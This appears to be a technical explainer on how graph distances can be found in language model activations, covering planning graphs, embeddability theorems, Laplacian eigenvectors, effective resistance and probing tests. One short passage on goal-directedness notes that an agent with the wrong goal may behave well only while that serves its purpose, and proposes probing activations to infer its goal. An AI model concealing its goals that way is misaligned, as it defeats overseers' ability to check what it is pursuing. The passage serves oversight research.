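# Graph Distance in Language Model Activations: How It Is Found and When the Methods Fail

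## Graphs, shortest paths and model activations

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Computer scientists often represent a planning problem as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a situation and each line is a single move, so a good plan is a short path through the graph. A language model computes a long list of numbers for every piece of text it processes, and these lists might reflect such a graph, with similar lists for situations a few moves apart and dissimilar lists for situations many moves apart. Researchers have looked for such layouts in both small networks trained on graphs and large general-purpose models. They have found several, but disagree about whether the models use them.

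### A puzzle as a graph

Blocks world is a standard puzzle in AI teaching. A move picks up a block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. In the version taught at the University of Basel, every move counts as one step. Three blocks have thirteen possible arrangements: one with all three on the table, six with a tower of two beside a loose block, and six with a tower of three. If each arrangement is a node and an edge joins every two arrangements that are one move apart, the puzzle becomes a graph with 13 nodes and 15 edges. *Discrete Planning* (LaValle, 2006) gives the general definition, in which the nodes are the states of a problem and an edge runs from one state to another if some action available in the first produces the second.

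A room map can be treated as a graph in the same way. LaValle's *Planning Algorithms* divides a floor into square tiles, so a robot on tile (3, 4) that steps one tile up moves to (3, 5). An obstacle removes its tile's node and all its edges. Two tiles on opposite sides of a long wall can therefore be many moves apart even when the straight-line distance between them is short, and planning depends on the number of moves.

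Suppose the goal in the block puzzle is a tower with A on B and B on C. The thirteen arrangements then lie at these distances from it:

| Moves to the goal | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 0 | A on B on C |
| 1 | B on C, with A on the table |
| 2 | all three on the table; B on A, with C on the table |
| 3 | A on B, A on C, C on A or C on B, with the remaining block on the table; C on B on A |
| 4 | B on A on C; A on C on B; B on C on A; C on A on B |

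With this distance table, a planner only has to look one move ahead and choose the state closest to the goal. For example, when C is on A and B is on the table, the goal is three moves away. One move can lead to a tower of three (distance 4), C on B (distance 3) or all blocks on the table (distance 2), so the planner chooses the last. From there, the best move puts B on C, at distance 1, and the next move finishes the tower.

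The rule works on every graph in which the goal is reachable. A state at distance d from the goal has at least one neighbour at distance d − 1, the next state on a shortest path. It has no neighbour closer than that, or its own distance would be less than d. Stepping to the neighbour with the smallest distance therefore reduces the distance to the goal by exactly one each time. *Navigation functions*, a section of LaValle's textbook, writes the rule as u* = argmin φ(f(x, u)), where x is the current state, u ranges over the actions available there, f(x, u) is the resulting state, and φ assigns each state a number, such as its distance to the goal.

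The numbers have to be good estimates of distance, though. Counting how many of the goal's two conditions (A on B, B on C) are unmet can mislead a planner. With A on B and C on the table, only one condition is unmet but the goal is three moves away, whereas with all the blocks on the table, two are unmet and the goal is two moves away. A planner that starts with A on B and always picks the move that leaves the fewest conditions unmet will put C on top of A. Its only move is then to take C off again, so it will repeat these two moves forever.

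*Computing navigation functions*, from the same textbook, describes how to find exact distances by searching backwards from the goal and recording how many edges separate each state from it. The resulting table can be very large, since three blocks have 13 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091. If a planner could instead compute a vector (a list of coordinates) from each state's description, and if subtracting two vectors gave the distance between their states, it could compare a few neighbours without building the table. A distance-like layout inside a language model would therefore be useful to the model.

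### Terms and rules

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join them. An edge can be followed both ways in an undirected graph, but only from its start to its end in a directed one. A self-loop is an edge that joins a node to itself, as when a robot pushes against a wall and stays where it was. A simple graph is undirected, has no self-loops and has at most one edge between any two nodes. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge links each node to the next, and a graph is connected if there is a path between any two nodes. The block puzzle's graph is simple and connected.

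The graph distance d(u, v), or hop distance, is the number of edges on a shortest path from u to v. There may be several shortest paths. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025), a study of small networks trained to find shortest paths, instead measures a path's length by its number of nodes, so a path of length 2 has one edge.

A mathematical distance must meet three conditions. It is zero from a point to itself and positive between different points. It is symmetric, so d(u, v) = d(v, u). It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(u, w) ≤ d(u, v) + d(v, w), which means that a detour through v never makes the trip shorter. Hop distance on a connected undirected graph meets all three conditions. It satisfies the triangle inequality because a path from u to v followed by a path from v to w is a route from u to w.

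Real planning problems often break these conditions. Linköping University's *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018) gives two examples. Cracking an egg can't be undone, so the distance from the whole egg to the cracked one is 1, but no path leads back. And if no action buys or loses a helicopter, the states with a helicopter and the states without one form separate connected components, and the distance between them is infinite by convention. Straight-line distance between vectors is always symmetric and finite, so no arrangement of vectors can reproduce the distances in either state space exactly. Even graphs that meet the conditions may not fit without distortion.

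### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cohen and colleagues' networks have a vocabulary of only 16 tokens, of which ten are node labels and six are markers that separate the parts of the problem. Each edge takes three tokens, two for its nodes and one to mark its end. Large models have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, and they can receive a graph as a list of edges, a map drawn in characters, or a stream of ordinary words whose order follows the edges of a hidden graph.

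The model first turns each token into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The running sum at each token is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

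Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 32 in each layer. For the token at position t, a head assigns a weight P(t, s) to each position s up to and including t. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head then adds the sum over s of P(t, s) · W · h(s) to the activation at t, where h(s) is the vector at position s and W is a matrix fixed in training. The head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Because s never exceeds t, an activation can reflect only the text up to that point. If a prompt lists a graph's edges in order, the vector for an early edge cannot reflect a shortcut listed later.

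ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* describes how two kinds of attention head combine to form an induction circuit. A previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about that token forward. An induction head attends to the position just after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Together, they predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. When the text is a walk along a graph, every word is a neighbour of the one before it, so this rule produces legal moves without using any notion of distance. Keeping to the edges of a graph therefore doesn't show that a model represents how far apart the nodes are.

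Experimenters must also choose which activations to use as the vector for a state. Each token and layer has a different activation, and a state may appear many times in a prompt or take a whole paragraph to describe. They may average over all recent occurrences of a word, average over a whole description, or use the activations at the last few tokens before the model answers.

### Three claims about distance

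Reports of "graph structure" in activations can mean three different things, and evidence for one often gets taken as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that distance is decodable, so a probe, a small model trained on the activations, can recover it. A stronger claim is that the layout matches the graph, so the distance between two states' activation vectors, measured without a trained transformation, rises with the number of moves between the states. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a survey of how AI systems represent their surroundings, sets roughly this requirement for a representation fit for planning, where the distance from a state's vector to the goal's vector should approximate the remaining cost. The third claim is causal, that the model uses the layout to choose its next step, so changing the layout would predictably change the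 choice.

A linear probe can decode distance in a graph from vectors whose layout doesn't match the graph. For example, the thirteen block arrangements could each have their own axis, so that each vector has a 1 in one place and 0 in the other twelve. Every pair of vectors is then √2 apart, however far apart the two arrangements are in the graph. A linear probe whose thirteen weights are the distances in the table above still gives the exact distance to the goal, because the vector identifies the arrangement and the weights supply its distance.

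Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found a similar case in a real model. They arranged the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long series of neighbouring pairs from it. They then computed the principal components of the seven averaged activations, which are the directions along which the vectors vary, ordered from most variation to least. The first two components showed the ordinary calendar week, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. Distances on the new ring can be read from the third and fourth components alone, but distances between the full vectors depend more on the calendar. For instance, if the shuffled ring joined every second day, Monday and Tuesday would be three steps apart, the maximum on a seven-node ring, but the first two components would still place them side by side. The model nonetheless learned to name valid neighbours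 on the new ring, given enough examples. The evidence for the layout comes from plots, so it is less exact than a probe's error rate.

A model can represent meaning well without the distances between its vectors matching distances in the graph. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared vector distance in four pretrained models with the length of the best plan, using 21,003 pairs of states and goals from nine planning problems written in English, including blocks world. After they controlled for prompt length, the correlation fell to nearly zero for all four models.

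*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of activations that match a graph's layout without the model using that layout. The paper tested four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13b, on walks over grids and neighbouring pairs from lines, with an arbitrary word for each node. As the text grew longer, distances between the words' activations generally began to correlate with distances on the graph. The models then had to give a valid next word in two conditions. They did well when the walk was at the start of their own reply, so that the next word continued it. They did badly when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better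 where the models failed. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if it is present there but plays no causal part in the response.

That leaves open what happens when the models succeed. In the ICLR Blogposts experiments, switching off the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on a grid walk from about 0.90 to about 0.40, while the grid remained visible in the activations. So the layout is not enough to produce good steps, though it might still contribute to them. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that it does contribute. They took the average difference between the same model's activations on grid walks and on ring walks, and added it to activations on new ring walks. This moved the model's preferences 45% of the way towards the grid's neighbours, while random vectors of the same size had almost no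 effect. The result is causal evidence for a signal about which graph the model is on, but it does not isolate the distances between nodes.

### Why a readable distance would matter

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties in inferring an AI agent's goal from its behaviour. An agent may miss its goal because it lacks the skill to reach it, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as that serves its purpose. Reading the agent's distance to a destination from its activations could help with both, because an observer could check several candidate destinations before the agent acts and see which one it was approaching.

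Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes and trained probes on its activations to recover the number of steps left to the goal. The probes were off by about three steps on average, even though the goal was marked in the prompt, which makes it an easier target than a goal the prompt doesn't state. They also replaced activations with ones copied from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them at one layer at a time changed the model's move in none of 456 trials, while replacing them at all layers at once changed it every time. The activations evidently contain the information that determines the move, but a probe that reads distance at a single layer may be reading a copy that the move doesn't depend on.

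## Which graph distances can be stored as distances between vectors

For most connected undirected graphs, hop distances cannot be reproduced exactly as straight-line (Euclidean) distances between vectors. In a ring of four nodes, for example, two opposite nodes are two hops apart, and each of the other two nodes is one hop from both. Those other two nodes would both have to sit at the midpoint, but they are also two hops apart. Many more graphs, including the grids and rings that Park and colleagues used, can be represented if the match is allowed to be looser.

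### Exact and squared distances

The ring's four nodes, A, B, C and D in order, can't be placed as points whose straight-line distances equal their hop distances. Neighbours are one hop apart, while A and C are two hops apart, as are B and D. B would have to be at distance 1 from both A and C, which are 2 apart, so B would have to be their midpoint. The same is true of D, so B and D would be at distance 0 instead of 2. Extra dimensions don't help, because two points have only one midpoint in any number of dimensions.

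*Different forms of metric characterizations of classes of Banach spaces* (2011) extends this argument to show that the only finite, simple, connected graphs that can fit exactly are paths, whose nodes lie in a row, and complete graphs, in which every two nodes share an edge. Grids, branching trees, rings of four or more nodes and the block puzzle therefore can't fit exactly.

The looser match requires only that the squared distance between two vectors equal the number of hops. A square with sides of length 1 does this for the four-node ring. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners are √2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 2, matching the hop counts. A planner can still tell which of two nodes is closer, because squaring distances doesn't change which is smaller.

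A test by the mathematician I. J. Schoenberg determines whether a table of squared distances can come from a set of points. *On the Structure of Isometrically Embeddable Metric Spaces* (Nowak, Ortiz Marrero and Young, 2018) applies it to graphs. The test gives the points x₁, …, xₙ weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to zero, multiplies each pair's squared distance by the pair's two weights, and adds up the results. Expanding the squares shows that the total is −|w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ|², which is never positive. If some choice of weights gives a positive total for a proposed table, then no points have those distances. Schoenberg also proved the converse, that suitable points exist if no choice of weights gives a positive total.

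In the four-node ring, A and C get weight +1 and B and D get weight −1. An exact match would need squared distances of 1 between neighbours and 4 between opposite nodes. The two opposite pairs would then contribute 4 each and the four neighbouring pairs −1 each, for a total of 4, so an exact match is impossible. Squared distances of 1 and 2 would give 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, which is allowed.

Some graphs fail even the looser test. Suppose a start room and a goal room each have doors to the same three middle rooms, and there are no other doors. This is the complete bipartite graph K(2,3): it has a group of two nodes and a group of three, and every node has an edge to every node in the other group but to none in its own. Rooms in different groups are one hop apart and rooms in the same group are two hops apart. Put a weight of 3 on the start and the goal and −2 on each middle room:

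- The start and the goal contribute 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.
- The three pairs of middle rooms contribute (−2) × (−2) × 2 = 8 each, or 24.
- The six doors contribute 3 × (−2) × 1 = −6 each, or −36.

The total is 6, so no vectors, in any number of dimensions, have these five rooms' hop distances as their squared distances. *On quadratic embeddability of bipartite graphs and theta graphs* (Młotkowski, Skrzypczyk and Wojtylak, 2024) compares graphs by doubling the total, dividing it by the sum of the squared weights, and finding the weights that make the result largest. A graph's hop distances can be stored as squared distances between vectors if this maximum is zero or less. For K(2,3) it is 12/30 = 0.4.

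Other ways of measuring distance don't solve the problem. Campbell, Hendrey and colleagues recall in *Metric graphs of negative type* (2025) that any graph whose hop distances fit as sums of absolute coordinate differences also fits as squared distances. K(2,3) doesn't fit as squared distances, so it doesn't fit as these sums either. Shrinking long distances more strongly can make a particular graph fit. For example, K(2,3) would fit if the squared distances equalled the hop counts raised to the power 0.7. But *Properties of Algorithmic Information Distance* (2025) shows that for every fixed positive power, some larger complete bipartite graph fails.

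### Which planning graphs pass

A bipartite graph is one whose nodes split into two groups, with edges only between the groups. Młotkowski and colleagues explain that such a graph passes the squared test if and only if its nodes can be labeled with strings of bits so that the hop distance between any two nodes equals the number of bits in which their strings differ.

The nodes of a four-by-four grid can be given binary labels that differ in as many bits as the nodes are steps apart. The four columns are numbered 000, 100, 110 and 111, the rows are numbered the same way, and each node's label joins its column and row numbers. Each step changes one bit, so the number of differing bits is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two nodes. The six bits can serve as coordinates, and Llama-3.1-8B's activations have more than enough dimensions for them. A six-node ring can also be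 labeled this way, using 000, 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001, which are six of the eight corners of a cube.

The block puzzle isn't bipartite, because it contains three triangles, which all share the state with every block on the table. The other two corners of one triangle, for example, are the state with A on B and the state with A on C. Each of the six unshared corners also has an edge to a tower of three blocks. Młotkowski and colleagues note that joining two passing graphs at a single node produces another passing graph. Triangles and single edges both pass, so the whole puzzle does too. Trees pass for the same reason, since they consist of single edges joined at nodes.

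Long alternative routes can prevent a graph's distances from being stored exactly, even as squared distances between vectors. Campbell and colleagues prove that if a graph has three separate routes between the same two junctions, each with at least one node along the way, then replacing every edge with a chain of 181 edges always produces a graph with no exact layout of this kind. Grids have many such junctions and still have exact layouts, so the number of routes isn't decisive by itself. But a building with long corridors and several independent loops may not have one.

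### The Laplacian and its eigenvectors

A standard way of turning any connected undirected graph into vectors, whether or not an exact layout exists, starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. D has each node's degree, its number of edges, on the diagonal. For a path of four nodes, L is

```
 1  −1   0   0
−1   2  −1   0
 0  −1   2  −1
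 0   0  −1   1
```

Give each node i a number f(i). Multiplying this list by L gives, at each node, the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. Multiplying by f once more gives

f · Lf = the sum of (f(u) − f(v))² over all edges between nodes u and v.

This quantity is the Dirichlet energy, and it is low when neighbours have similar numbers. If each node has a vector instead of a number, the energy is the sum of the coordinates' energies, which equals the sum of squared distances between neighbours' vectors. Park and colleagues apply it to averaged activations. Their formula counts every edge twice, which doubles the energy but doesn't affect comparisons.

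Low energy alone proves little, because giving every node the same vector reduces it to zero. Requiring each coordinate's values to sum to zero across all nodes, and their squares to sum to one, rules this out. Each new coordinate must also be perpendicular to the earlier ones, because otherwise it could repeat the first.

Under these constraints, the lowest-energy coordinates are eigenvectors of L. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L merely rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. For a connected graph, the smallest eigenvalue λ₁ is 0 and its eigenvector v₁ has the same number at every node. All the other eigenvalues are positive. Because L is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, and every f is a mixture c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ with energy

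c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + cₙ²λₙ.

The entries of f sum to zero, so c₁ is 0. Their squares sum to one, so c₂², …, cₙ² also sum to one. The energy is therefore an average of λ₂, …, λₙ weighted by c₂², …, cₙ², and it is lowest when all the weight is on λ₂. This makes v₂, the Fiedler vector, the best single coordinate. The next coordinate has to be perpendicular to v₂, so the same reasoning gives v₃, and so on. A spectral embedding uses the first few of these eigenvectors as the nodes' coordinates.

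For the four-node path, λ₂ is 0.586 and the Fiedler vector is 0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653. These values put the nodes in the right order, but the gaps between neighbours are 0.383, 0.541 and 0.383, when they should be equal because each is one hop. The evenly spaced values that meet the constraints are 0.671, 0.224, −0.224 and −0.671, and their energy is slightly higher, at 0.600 compared with 0.586. So a model that minimised Dirichlet energy perfectly would represent the distances on a simple line slightly wrong.

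A ring needs two coordinates. For a ring of six nodes, λ₂ and λ₃ both equal 1. One eigenvector is proportional to 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½, which gives the second and sixth nodes the same value although they are two hops apart. The other is proportional to 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87, which separates them. Using both as coordinates places the nodes at the corners of a regular hexagon. If its sides have length 1, nodes that are one, two and three hops apart are at distances 1, √3 and 2.

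The two eigenvalues are equal, so rotating or reflecting the hexagon doesn't change its energy, and software that computes the eigenvectors may return any of these versions. An axis found in a model's activations could therefore look nothing like a computed eigenvector even if both come from the same hexagon. The distances between nodes are the same in every version.

*Lᵖ-distortion and p-spectral gap of finite graphs* (Jolissaint and Valette, 2011) measures how badly a layout fits a graph by its distortion, which is the largest ratio of vector distance to hop distance divided by the smallest ratio. A perfect fit has a distortion of 1. The hexagon's ratios are 1, 0.87 and 0.67, so its distortion is 1.5. The paper shows that no Euclidean layout of the six-node ring does better, in any number of dimensions. The regular polygon is the best layout for every ring with an even number of nodes,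 and its distortion never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. Some graphs need much more distortion. For expanders, which are sparse graphs with no bottlenecks, it grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of nodes, and no graph needs more than a constant times log n. So no model could accurately store the hop distances of a large expander as straight-line distances.

Some researchers, including Cohen and colleagues, use a normalised Laplacian instead, which reduces the influence of nodes with many edges. The eigenvectors of the two versions are the same if every node has the same degree, as on a ring, but usually differ otherwise.

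### Effective resistance

A spectral embedding keeps neighbours close together, but it can put distant nodes in the wrong order of distance. Designers sometimes reward agents for getting closer to a goal in such an embedding. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to reach a goal, some of them in grid mazes. They found states that were nearer to the goal than others in the maze but farther from it in the embedding, so this reward could penalise an agent for moving towards the goal.

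They correct this by dividing each eigenvector by √λ, which gives more weight to the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. These change slowly across the graph and so separate its distant parts. In the routes they plotted, the scaled distance fell steadily as the agent approached the goal. Agents that received the scaled reward reached the same performance in less than half the training steps.

With all the eigenvectors from v₂ to vₙ, the squared distance between nodes i and j after scaling is

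R(i, j) = the sum of (vₖ(i) − vₖ(j))² / λₖ over k = 2, …, n.

R is the effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance between two nodes when every edge is a one-ohm resistor. Resistances along a single route add. Separate routes between the same two points combine by the rule 1/R = 1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + …, so every extra route lowers the total. *Effective resistance is more than distance* (2020) and *Generalized Resistance Geometry from Kron Reduction and Effective Resistance* (2026) both describe how n nodes become n points in n − 1 dimensions whose squared distances are the effective resistances. Such points exist for the effective resistances of K(2,3), though not for its hop distances.

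After scaling, the eigenvector contributions for each pair of nodes in the four-node path add up to the hop distance. The three eigenvectors contribute 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 between the first two nodes, for a total of 1, and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 between the middle two, also for a total of 1. Between the two ends, the total is 3. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) gives the general rule that effective resistance equals hop distance exactly when only one path joins the two nodes, which is true of every pair in a tree.

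On a six-node ring, two routes join every pair of nodes, so the resistances are smaller than the hop counts and grow more and more slowly:

| Hops | Length on a hexagon with side 1 | Squared length between cube corners | Effective resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |

All three layouts keep the order of the distances, which is all a planner needs. Effective resistance also works for the block puzzle. Two corners of a triangle are connected by one route of one edge and another of two edges, so the resistance between them is 2/3. Distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hops to the goal tower become 0, 1, 1.67, either 2.33 or 2.67, and 3.33, so a planner that always moves to the state closest to the goal would make the same moves as before.

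However, many parallel routes can reverse the order. In the five-room example, three routes of two doors each connect the start to the goal, which gives a resistance of 2/3. The resistance between the start and a middle room is also 2/3, although they are only one hop apart. Adding a fourth middle room lowers the resistance from the start to the goal to 1/2, and from the start to a middle room to 5/8. The goal is then closer to the start in resistance than a middle room is, even though it is two hops away.

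Effective resistance is also proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from one node to the other and back. Using only the first few scaled eigenvectors gives an approximation. Wang and colleagues bound the error in the commute time by a constant times the sum of 1/λ over the omitted eigenvectors, where λ is each eigenvector's eigenvalue. These eigenvalues are the largest, so each term in the sum is relatively small.

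In large graphs, effective resistance can lose almost all information about distance. *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading* (von Luxburg, Radl and Hein, 2010) proves that in many large, well-connected graphs the resistance between nodes u and v approaches 1/d(u) + 1/d(v), where d is the number of edges at a node. If both nodes have 100 edges, the resistance is about 0.02 whether they are two hops apart or five. Every other node then has the same nearest neighbour, the node with the most edges. The paper reports that resistances are often close to this limit in graphs of about 1,000 nodes.

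The electrical picture explains the result. Current leaving u has to pass through its d(u) edges, which together have a resistance of 1/d(u), and current arriving at v meets a resistance of 1/d(v) in the same way. In between, the current can spread over so many routes that they add almost no resistance. Similarly, a random walker wanders for so long before finding v that its starting point no longer affects when it gets there. The argument requires nodes with many edges and a graph without severe bottlenecks. It doesn't apply to the grids in language-model experiments, where no node has more than four edges however large the grid becomes, so it isn't a reason to avoid using effective resistance on them.

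### Following an eigenvector to the goal

A planner with a single goal needs only one number per state. Steinerberger (2020), in *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem*, obtains such numbers from the Laplacian by fixing the goal's value at 0 and minimising the Dirichlet energy of the rest, with their squares summing to one. The solution, φ, is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue after one deletes the goal's row and column from L. From any starting node, the method moves repeatedly to the neighbour with the lowest φ. (Cohen and colleagues derived a related rule from their transformers, but it compares edges instead of nodes.)

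On the six-node ring, φ is proportional to 0.5, 0.87 and 1 at one, two and three hops from the goal, so the method always takes a shortest path.

Steinerberger proved that it reaches the goal on every simple connected graph. If deleting the goal splits the graph into pieces, one solves each piece separately. Within a piece φ is positive at every node, and at a node v with d(v) edges the eigenvector equation says that

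d(v)φ(v) − (the sum of φ over v's neighbours) = μφ(v),

where μ is the eigenvalue. The right-hand side is positive, so the neighbours' average is below φ(v) and at least one neighbour has a lower value. The walk can therefore always continue downhill, and it can stop only at the goal.

The proof doesn't establish how long the walk will be, but Steinerberger proved that on trees it is always as short as possible. In his experiments, it was also the shortest for every pair of nodes in several well-known symmetric graphs, and he found no failures in random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes in which each pair had at least a 10% chance of sharing an edge. On other graphs, the walk was sometimes longer than necessary. In the worst case he reports, on a map that Martin Gardner published in 1975, one walk took 22 steps instead of 17, though the average walk on that map was only 0.08 steps too long.

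He asked whether the detours have a limit, and Yancey and Yancey (2021) showed in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths* that they don't. One of their constructions connects the goal u to another node v by a direct edge and by many long routes of equal length. Suppose there are ten routes of four edges each. The values of φ along each route from u to v are then proportional to 0, 0.47, 0.83, 1.00 and 0.92. A walker on the last node before v could reach the goal in two steps by way of v. Instead it turns back and takes three steps, because the node behind it has a lower value (0.83) than v (0.92). The single edge from v to the goal lowers φ(v), but the ten edges to the long routes keep it high. With enough routes of 100 edges each, a walker in the same position would take 99 steps instead of two.

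Steinerberger had suggested running the method in both directions and keeping the shorter path, and had hoped that failures might be rare. Yancey and Yancey built other graphs in which both directions give arbitrarily long detours for close to half of all pairs of nodes. The low averages Steinerberger found on the graphs he tried therefore don't hold for graphs in general.

They also found a version that always gives a shortest path. It minimises the largest difference across any edge instead of the sum of squared differences, again with the goal at 0 and the squared values summing to one. If no edge can have a difference above s, a node d hops from the goal can have a value of at most s × d. The solution gives every node this maximum, so each node's value is its hop distance from the goal multiplied by a constant.

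## How researchers test activations for distance structure

Researchers mainly use five tests to look for such layouts in a language model. Two fit a probe to the activations, and the other three compute a score directly from the activations. Researchers also need controls, because all five tests can give good scores for the wrong reasons. None of the tests shows that the model uses the layout, so researchers also need experiments that change the activations.

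### Fitting a probe

In the simplest test, a researcher uses a linear probe to predict a number, such as the steps left to a goal, from one activation. The researcher collects activations h₁, …, h_N with their correct numbers y₁, …, y_N, and fits the probe by finding the weights w and constant b that minimise the sum of (w · hᵢ + b − yᵢ)². The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. A high R² on new data shows that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, plus a constant, closely predicts the distance to the goal. It doesn't show that the activations are arranged like the graph, because the probe also succeeds when every state has its own axis.

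Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, use a probe that works on pairs of nodes. It takes the absolute difference between the two nodes' vectors in each coordinate and predicts the distance as a weighted sum of these differences. Some weights may be negative, so the predicted distances can violate the triangle inequality or even be negative. A good score therefore doesn't show that the nodes have positions whose separations equal the distances.

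Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, test for actual positions. They studied BERT and ELMo, two early language models, and asked whether the models represent a sentence's grammar, which linguists can draw as a tree with a word at each node. Their structural probe is a matrix B that turns each word's activation h into a point Bh with k coordinates. Fitting adjusts B to minimise the average, over all pairs of words in each sentence, of

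| d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where d(i, j) is the number of edges between words i and j in the tree. All sentences share the same B.

Hewitt and Manning squared the vector distance because this worked better in practice. Squared distances can also match the hop distances in any tree exactly. If a graph contains K(2,3)'s pattern of distances, some error would remain however good the model's representation was. The probe's matrix B may also map two different activations to the same point, so a probe distance of zero doesn't mean that the model represents two words identically.

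Researchers score the structural probe in two ways. They measure the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and they join the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then calculate the share of true edges it contains. One layer of BERT-large scored 0.86 on the first measure and 82.5% on the second. Accuracy stopped improving once k, the number of dimensions the probe uses, reached 64 or 128. The activations had up to 1,024 dimensions, so the tree took up only a small part of the space.

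The second score depends only on the order of the distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that this order is enough to recover a tree. The score works badly for other graphs, such as a four-by-four grid, which has 24 edges. A tree on sixteen nodes has only 15, so even perfect distances would recover at most 63% of the grid's edges.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* by predicting whether two nodes are neighbours. They gave models random walks on grids with a fruit name at each node. Their probe gives a pair of nodes the probability σ(β − ‖Bhᵤ − Bhᵥ‖²) of sharing an edge, where β is a fitted constant and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random pair of neighbours gets a higher probability than a random pair of non-neighbours,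 and guessing gives 0.5. A high score shows that neighbours usually lie closer together than non-neighbours, but a node five hops away could still be nearer than one two hops away.

### Scores without fitting

Researchers can test the layout directly by correlating distances between activations with distances in the graph. Lepori and colleagues average each word's activations over a window of 50 tokens, measure the straight-line distance between each pair of averages, and correlate these distances with the number of rows plus the number of columns between the words. On an open grid this sum, the Manhattan distance, equals the hop distance. Because this test involves no fitting, a high correlation shows that the graph shapes the full activations, not only a part picked out by a probe.

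A good layout can have a correlation below 1. Arranging the six-node ring as a regular hexagon gives a correlation of 0.96, because the distances grow more slowly than the hop counts, though the rank correlation is 1. A low correlation doesn't rule out a layout either, since something else can dominate the distances, as the ordinary calendar did in the experiment with shuffled weekdays.

The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sixteen nodes give 120 pairs, but moving one node changes its distances to all 15 others, so the pairs aren't independent observations. Researchers can make a fairer comparison by randomly reassigning the nodes to the vectors many times and counting how often the resulting correlation is at least as high as the real one.

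Dirichlet energy depends only on the distances between neighbours. A low value is meant to show that the model has placed neighbours close together, but the energy also falls if all the vectors shrink or move closer together, and it reaches zero when they coincide. Lepori et al. and Matsutani et al. therefore divide it by the sum of squared distances between all pairs. Park et al. report the unnormalised energy but check it by centring the activations and dividing by their standard deviation, which gave similar but noisier curves.

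Normalising makes the score independent of scale, but a lower score still doesn't always mean a more accurate layout. For a four-by-four grid, the scores are:

| Layout of the sixteen nodes | Normalised energy |
|---|---|
| Every two nodes equally far apart | 0.200 |
| Six-bit labels, whose squared distances equal the hop counts | 0.075 |
| Flat, evenly spaced grid | 0.0375 |
| Evenly spaced columns, with each column's four nodes at one point | 0.0375 |
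| Lowest possible score | 0.0366 |

The layout that has lost all information about rows scores as well on energy as the full grid, and better than the labels that match every hop distance. Energy can show that neighbours have moved together, but researchers need other tests to establish how nodes that aren't neighbours are arranged.

A more detailed test compares the principal components of the averaged activations with the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. Each principal component gives every node a coordinate, so both it and an eigenvector are lists of n numbers. The score is the absolute cosine between the two lists, which is 1 if they match up to scale and sign and 0 if they are orthogonal. Park and colleagues prove that if activations minimise Dirichlet energy while keeping a set amount of spread in several directions, their first two principal components are v₂ and v₃. In Llama-3.1-8B,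 the cosines were about 0.95 for a square grid and 0.75 for a hexagonal one. Random lists for sixteen nodes would average about 0.2.

On rings and square grids, however, v₂ and v₃ have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of them is equally valid. If the activations form a perfect hexagon turned by 45 degrees, each component has a cosine of only 0.71 with its matching eigenvector. A safer test compares the plane spanned by the two components with the plane spanned by the two eigenvectors. It adds the four squared cosines between the components and the eigenvectors, then halves the total. The result is 1 whenever the planes coincide, whatever the rotation.

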